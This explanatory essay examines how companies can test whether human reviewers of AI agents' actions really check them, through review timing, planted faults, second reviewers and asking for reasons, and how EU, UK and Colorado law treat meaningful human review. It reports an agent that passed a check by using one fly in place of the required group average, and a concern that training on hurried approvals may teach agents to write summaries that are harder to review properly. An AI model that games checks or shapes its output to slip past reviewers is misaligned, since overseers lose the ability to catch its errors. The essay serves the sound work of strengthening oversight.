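Suppose one of the sample company's reviewers approves all 400 actions requested in a five-hour shift, and each request comes with a 300-word record of the agent's earlier steps. At 200 words a minute, each record takes 90 seconds to read. The reviewer could read at most 200 records in the shift at that speed, so they must have approved at least 200 actions without reading the whole record.

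The totals don't prove much else.

| Claim | What the shift's totals show |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer read every record in full | False, unless they read twice as fast as assumed |
| Each action got 45 seconds | Unknown, since 10 seconds on 360 actions and six minutes on 40 gives the same average |
| The reviewer approved something dangerous | Unknown, since there may have been nothing dangerous to refuse |
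| More time would have improved the decisions | Unknown until someone tests it |

Skipping a record can also be reasonable. If 300 of the requests were to run the same test suite, a good reviewer would pass them quickly and spend the time elsewhere.

A shift in which the reviewer refuses nothing looks more suspicious the more often the agents get something wrong. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 67% of 400-action shifts contain no dangerous actions, so even a perfect reviewer would refuse nothing in most shifts. If one in 100 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of shifts contain none. Most companies don't know which figure is closer to theirs. A refusal rate that falls over several months is just as ambiguous, because the agents may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped looking.

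### Timing the reviews

The company should log when a reviewer opens each request, when they decide, and which files they open in between. It should then compare how long reviews take by type of request, because an overall average mixes trivial requests with difficult ones.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two warning signs: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They also propose tracking whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise. This third check is probably the most useful, since a reviewer who approves sending a file without opening it can't know what is in it.

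The company can measure how long a careful review takes by asking a few skilled colleagues to review a sample of real requests with no time target. Some of the requests should contain planted faults, to show whether the slower reviews catch more. If careful reviewers need three minutes for a database change and the team usually takes 20 seconds, the team is probably not checking database changes.

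The gap can look worse than it is, because people who know they are being timed may read more slowly than they need to, and experienced reviewers recognise familiar requests. The log can also overstate how long people spend on a review, since a window may stay open while the reviewer does something else. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will wait it out before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance.

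### Planting faults

Seeded tests measure the catch rate directly. The company has to make sure that a planted action can't run if the reviewer approves it. A bad result is a catch rate well below the one assumed in the time budget, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The sample company could plant 100 faults in five weeks by planting one per reviewer per shift. Planting 20 in one shift would be quicker, but one request in 20 would be faulty, and the reviewer might become more watchful.

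A high catch rate can mislead too. The planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise them, for instance because the file names look invented. A reviewer who refuses half of all requests at random will catch about half of the faults, so the company should always report how many harmless requests reviewers refuse. The test also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

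Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems wiser than a penalty, which would encourage reviewers to hunt for fakes.

### A second reviewer

Another person can review a random sample of the same actions, with plenty of time and without seeing the first verdict. This second review can find real faults that nobody thought to plant. The clearest sign of a poor first review is a serious fault in an action the first reviewer approved.

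The share of verdicts on which the two agree is much less informative. Two people who each approve 99% of requests at random will agree 98% of the time. The company should look at the faults instead, and can use them to estimate how many both reviewers missed:

*Estimated total faults = faults the first found × faults the second found ÷ faults both found*

Suppose both people review the same 1,000 actions. The first finds 12 real faults and the second finds 10, six of which are the same. The first reviewer therefore caught 60% of the faults the second found. If the first reviewer also caught 60% of all the faults, there were about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so they both missed about four.

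The estimate assumes that each fault is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If they had the same training and overlook the same things, the estimate will be too low. A second reviewer from another team would help. At three minutes per action, repeating 20 reviews a day takes one of the team's 20 hours, and the sample reaches 1,000 after 50 working days.

### Asking for reasons

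The company can also show reviewers some of their past approvals and ask what each action did, what they checked and what would have made them refuse. It is a bad sign if they can't say what an action affected, or if they give the same reason every time.

Asking reviewers for a general justification of a past decision is the weakest of the tests. Someone who approves 400 actions a day will forget most of them, including ones they read, while an articulate reviewer can invent a convincing reason for a decision they made without reading. Asking within an hour of the decision about a detail that appears only in an attached file would be more revealing.

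Reasons written at the time of the decision avoid the memory problem, but at 30 seconds each, writing them for 400 approvals would take three hours and 20 minutes of a five-hour shift. Writing them for ten approvals chosen at random would take five minutes.

### Auditing, watching and steering

These tests suit people who approve items one by one. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), distinguish three other kinds of work: auditing an agent's actions afterwards, monitoring the agent live, and steering it with instructions and limits before it starts. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

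Auditing requires someone to reconstruct how the agent reached its result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab's rule was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers noticed only when they examined the agent's steps. A second reviewer who compared only the final numbers would also have passed it.

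Examining the steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 200 words a minute would take about 36 minutes, though a person could probably answer the question with a list and a map.

An overseer monitoring live has the same information but less time to interpret it, so they need a few well-chosen signs of trouble. One researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. A glance at the plot shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong, but some errors don't show up in it. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

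Minutes per decision is a poor measure for an overseer who watches live, because most of the time there is no decision to make. Surprise drills, like those for the veto window, are a better test.

With steering, the user does the work before the agent starts, because they have to foresee what might go wrong. The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the method to put in their instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, but writing long ones could require the researchers to do so much of the thinking that delegating the task saved little. A company can test its steering by giving the agent tasks that tempt it to exceed its limits and counting how often it stays within them.

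Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, whose researchers usually examined agents' work after the run. This evidence supports their account of auditing better than their account of live monitoring. They recommend that employers who require oversight also provide dedicated time, training and staff for it.

### How agents wear overseers down

A team that passes all these tests can fail them within months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. As agents do more of the work, people practise it less and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared for the rare case in which they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

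Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate models. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more confident and skimmable summaries, which are harder to review properly.

The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from people who use AI rather than oversee it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about someone whose job is to find an agent's mistakes. They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already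 under way.

Their remedies have uneven support.

**Deliberate friction** makes reviewers think before they approve, for instance by asking what evidence would change their mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did, but people rated the most helpful designs worst. Another form of friction is to have reviewers record a view before seeing the AI's answer, but in the heart-sound study this made final answers worse when the AI failed. A company should therefore test any added step with planted faults before making it permanent.

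**Rotation** moves people to other tasks before their attention fades. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate after 50 prompts, which fits this idea, but none of them changed tasks, so the experiment can't show that rotation helps. A company could test this by comparing catch rates before and after people change tasks.

**Skill practice** means regularly doing the work without AI. There is better evidence that using AI weakens skills than that practice restores them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall, and the study didn't test whether practice reverses it. If each of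 the sample company's reviewers practised for two and a half hours a week, practice would take a tenth of the team's time.

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful review, and to choose overseers who don't benefit from approving. These changes don't require reviewers to be more skilled, and they would address the kind of incentive Cigna had to keep its reviews short.

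### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs, although "support" could include time.

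For stand-alone systems, such as those employers use in hiring, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

British law gives people extra protection from significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, says in its AI guidance that a reviewer's involvement must be active, not just a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh that recommendation against all the available information. The office warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated.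 Time isn't one of these criteria, but reviewers need it to weigh all the available information.

Colorado's rules do mention the reviewer's time. The state's law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. If the person deciding sees an AI score for a job applicant, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial other information and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence of the person's authority and expertise also counts.

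The time criterion seems to be a late addition. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible lists of evidence for rebutting the presumption, and neither mentioned the reviewer's time.

The adopted rules include the example of a hiring manager who sees an AI score but also interviews every candidate and reads their work samples. This manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

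This is narrower than a duty to give every reviewer enough time, because the evidence helps decide whether the law covers the decision at all. The evidence also shows how much time a reviewer had, not how much they used. If a log shows that a reviewer had 45 seconds per applicant, it would be hard to argue that they had studied interviews and work samples, but even 20 minutes per applicant wouldn't prove that they had.

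If the law does apply, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review, to the extent that one is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the employer must complete it within 45 days and may not use AI to assist. The deadline does not set a minimum time for the reviewer to spend. An earlier draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have made employers keep timestamps and a written justification for each review, which are two of the records a test needs. It also treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign of meaningful review, although a reviewer who reversed decisions at random would show the same sign.

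Businesses object to the cost of compliance. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of that cost. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint resembles the one Johansson and colleagues made about clinical guidelines.

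The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney, as of 3 December the rules were not yet final, and a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Whether weak oversight is better than none

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't do, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of a human check then makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the developer shift the blame to the person who was supposed to check.

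Green would require a government agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The tests described above could supply some of that evidence, but only if the agency runs them in a trial, before it depends on the system.

One reply is that imperfect review still makes somebody answerable and gives people a way to appeal. Appeals can also use reviewers' time better than a quick check of every case. Suppose a company rejects 1,000 applicants and 5% ask for a review. Fifty hours of reviewer time would allow an hour for each of those 50 people, or three minutes for each of the 1,000. The person who appeals can also supply a fact that the first decision missed. In the EU, appeals have reversed social media moderation decisions.

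That defence works best when the decision can be reversed and the person it harms knows about it. It does little for someone who never learns that software rejected them, and an appeal can't restore a deleted database. Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. A reviewer who has 45 seconds per action and can't slow the queue fits that description.

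Green's criticism is therefore strongest for approvals of serious, irreversible actions. If reviewers of these actions miss most planted faults, the company should leave their approval out of its case for running the system, even if the law still requires human approval.
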